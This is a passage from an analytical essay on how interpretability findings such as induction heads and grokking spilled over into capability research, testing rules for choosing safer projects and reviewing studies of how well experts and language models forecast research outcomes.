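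Olsson and colleagues gave a reason to believe that such a simple skill mattered so much for language models, which made it a sensible target for a designer with limited time. Somebody would probably have found the weakness without their paper, because alternatives to attention that use less compute are valuable and many people were looking for one. The spillover was therefore a head start, perhaps of months, though nobody can measure it. It was also less valuable because the first tests were misleading.

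*MDN* credits the recall test to Arora and colleagues, who developed it from the tests for H3 and Hyena. A search for papers that cite the study of induction heads would miss papers that use the test but cite only *Zoology*, even if the study influenced them.

### Stated causes and courtesy citations

Researchers cite earlier work for many reasons, so a citation alone is weak evidence of spillover. The evidence is much stronger if the paper identifies a choice that followed from the finding. Hyena explains how its designers used recall and induction tasks, which makes induction heads a stated cause of its design. The acknowledgements include thanks to Nanda and colleagues for their analysis of grokking, which showed how a network adds numbers by rotation, but nothing in Hyena's design follows from that finding. Hyena does use Fourier transforms, but only to compute convolutions quickly, with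 a method from 1965.

The clearest stated cause comes from the Chinese company Baichuan. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, began with the finding that induction normally takes two layers and changed attention so that one would do. In a transformer each token has a key, which other tokens search, and a value, which they receive when they find a match. The change mixes each token's key and value with those of the token before it:

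new keyᵢ = α₁·keyᵢ + α₂·keyᵢ₋₁

new valueᵢ = β₁·valueᵢ + β₂·valueᵢ₋₁

If training sets α₁ to 0, α₂ to 1, β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 0, each token has its predecessor's key but its own value. The query for "cat" from the second "cat" then directly matches the key at "sat".

The change adds only four parameters per head. A one-layer model with the change learned induction faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. The team also trained models with 2.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and with 19 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and reports better performance or faster learning at all scales. These runs used private data, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly.

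Olsson and colleagues had already made almost the same change to the keys. To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, they built transformers that mixed each key with the previous one. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they normally lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training. Participants in the 2023 debate over publishing knew of no interpretability work that had directly revealed a way to improve models. This experiment comes close to being an example, although it tested a hypothesis on models with one or two layers.

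*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) also credits an interpretability finding. To compare architectures quickly before a full training run, the team assembled a set of artificial tasks that take minutes. Several test recall. Another tests compression and is based on the finding that early layers gather information from several tokens into one, so that later layers can decode it. The team then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that designs that did better on the tasks tended to have lower perplexity for the same amount of computation. The best new designs reduced perplexity by up to 20%. Interpretability helped by making the search for better architectures faster, and the same tests can be used on future designs.

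Capability researchers have used steering, which includes activation addition, to train small models, and influence functions to select data for robots. In both cases they adopted a method rather than a finding. The 2026 networks designed to skip the memorising phase of grokking, however, are explicitly based on a finding, the modular-addition result.

### What each rule would have advised

In the table, "passes" means someone applying the rule at the start would have approved the interpretability project, and "fails" means the rule would have counted against it. These are judgements, and a team that wanted to do the work could have disputed several of them.

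| Interpretability project | Later capability use | Type of link | Small or old models | Diagnostic tool | Safety-specific target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Tests for H3 and Hyena; Baichuan's change to attention | Stated cause | Passes, mostly | Fails | Fails |
| Grokking in modular addition | Thanks in Hyena; networks for modular arithmetic | Courtesy; stated cause | Passes | Fails | Fails |
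| How early layers gather information | Compression test for new architectures | Stated cause | Unclear | Fails | Fails |
| Activation addition | Training small models to reason | Method reused | Passes | Unclear | Passes |
| Influence functions | Selecting training data for robots | Method reused | Unclear | Passes | Fails |

The rule about small models might not have stopped any of these projects. Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer network. Anthropic's researchers first found induction heads in two-layer models, and the largest model in their 2022 study was much smaller than GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Using small models didn't limit the spillover because the result was about how attention works, and a two-layer transformer has the same kind of attention as a large one. The rule is better at limiting spillover from findings that depend on a particular model, but those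 rarely help capability researchers anyway.

A preference for diagnostic tools would have counted against the induction-head study, which set out to explain in-context learning in transformers of any size. Hobbhahn and Chan's warning about foundational insights also fits this case well. But influence functions are a diagnostic tool and still helped the roboticists. Steering is hard to classify because it changes a model, so it is neither a detector nor a general law.

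The safety-target rule would also have counted against the induction-head study, though less clearly. Olsson and colleagues gave safety reasons for their topic. Abilities that appear suddenly during training are hard to prepare for, and in-context learning means a model's behaviour can change after testing. But in-context learning is also one of the most useful things a language model does, and the rule is to study behaviour with little commercial use. Activation addition easily satisfies the same rule, and it still spread to capability work.

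Induction heads are a poor independent test of the rules because much of the advice dates from 2023, when participants in the debate already knew about H3. People who write a rule with a particular failure in mind usually write one that catches it. Activation addition and influence functions are fairer tests in this respect, and each would have passed one of the rules.

A warning also isn't enough to show that a team should have dropped its project. Olsson and colleagues looked for signs that in-context learning involves a hidden optimisation process with its own aims, and found none. Safety researchers had long worried about this possibility. The team's account of induction heads also became a basis for later interpretability research. If the spillover was a few months' head start on cheaper architectures, only a researcher with a high λ would give up both benefits to prevent it.

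### What the cases leave out

Five projects are too few to support a success rate, and each is in the table because somebody used it. To judge a rule, we would need to know how many projects it flagged and how many it passed, both among those that caused spillover and among those that didn't, but the table has no harmless projects. The safety-target rule counts against four of the five, but much interpretability research has no safety-specific target. If 80% of all projects failed the rule, catching 80% of the harmful ones would be no better than flagging 80% of projects at random.

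Nobody appears to have counted the flagged projects that turned out to be harmless, but there are probably many. Xu and colleagues remarked in 2024 that many papers had analysed induction heads but few had used the analysis to change transformers. They made the remark in an introduction and did not survey the literature, and induction heads are one of the most promising findings for changing transformers. The remark suggests that most of the papers a strict rule would have blocked did little for capability, at least in public.

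Unpublished use inside companies could change this assessment. H3, Hyena and Baichuan's design are known because their creators published them and named their sources, but a company that finds a better way to train its flagship model has good reasons to keep it secret. The published cases also come largely from people designing alternatives to standard attention, who need to explain what attention does in order to replace it. Spillover through tools leaves less public evidence, so the public record is likely to overstate the share that comes from general insights, which makes the diagnostic-tool rule look better than it is.

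### How well researchers predict results

All the selection rules depend on forecasts, and the most direct evidence about forecasting in AI research comes from an easier problem, predicting which of two ideas will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested people and AI systems on this problem. Each pair of competing methods, such as two ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, came from the results of a single conference paper, so both had been tested under the same conditions. The better method was the one that had won on more benchmarks. In each test pair, at least one idea was newer than the training data of GPT-4.1, the main model used.

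Twenty-five specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs. Their majority votes were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Counting only the most accurate specialist on each topic, picked afterwards, raised this only to 60.0%. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs and able to look up earlier papers scored 64.4%.

| Forecaster | Test | Accuracy |
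|---|---|---|
| Majority of five specialists | 45 pairs | 48.9% |
| Best specialist on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| Trained system | Same 45 pairs | 64.4% |
| Trained system | Full set of 1,585 pairs | 77% |
| Trained system | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the specialists got 22, but this comparison is not very firm. Luck could explain part of the difference, the specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair, and the team describes the pairs as a challenging subset. Still, the specialists' votes agreed with the majority 75% of the time, so they shared much of their intuition about what works, and it didn't help them. A group that agrees on which interpretability projects are dangerous could also be wrong.

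The system's 77% is more encouraging for automated screening, and work on such forecasters has continued. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that its trained models generalize to new domains, based partly on a private test set from Wen and colleagues. *RAP* (2026) is about predicting research attention, which is closer to what a selection rule needs, since people have to notice a finding before they can use it. It cites a 2025 study in which language models outperformed experts at predicting neuroscience results, but also a 2026 study which found that scientific reasoning in frontier AI doesn't reliably translate into scientific forecasting.

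Predicting an experiment's result is still much easier than predicting its later uses. Wen and colleagues gave their forecasters two options to compare on a fixed set of benchmarks, and the answer was already known. Someone judging an interpretability project has to consider any use by anyone, with no end date. In early 2022, predicting H3 would have meant foreseeing that state space models were about to become competitive, that poor recall was holding them back, and that their designers would read a paper about transformers. Wen and colleagues also excluded much of interpretability by removing papers about "understanding" from their data, because those papers don't compare methods on benchmarks.

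Spillover is harder to catch if it is rare. Suppose one project in 20 causes spillover, and a system correctly classifies 77% of the projects that do and 77% of those that don't. It would flag about 26 of every 100 projects, and only about four of those would actually cause spillover. Training such a system would also require thousands of past projects with known consequences, but the public record has only a handful.

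A vaguer forecast would have been possible in 2022. Olsson and colleagues wrote that in-context learning was a capability the community was excited about, and they had changed the transformer's design to make it appear sooner. Anyone filling in the X-Risk Sheet for their draft could have ticked question 12, on whether the work facilitates research towards capability goals, without having heard of state space models. But ticking it would not have shown whether the work would save capability researchers a week or several years, and they would have needed a rough idea of that to decide whether the safety value was worth it.
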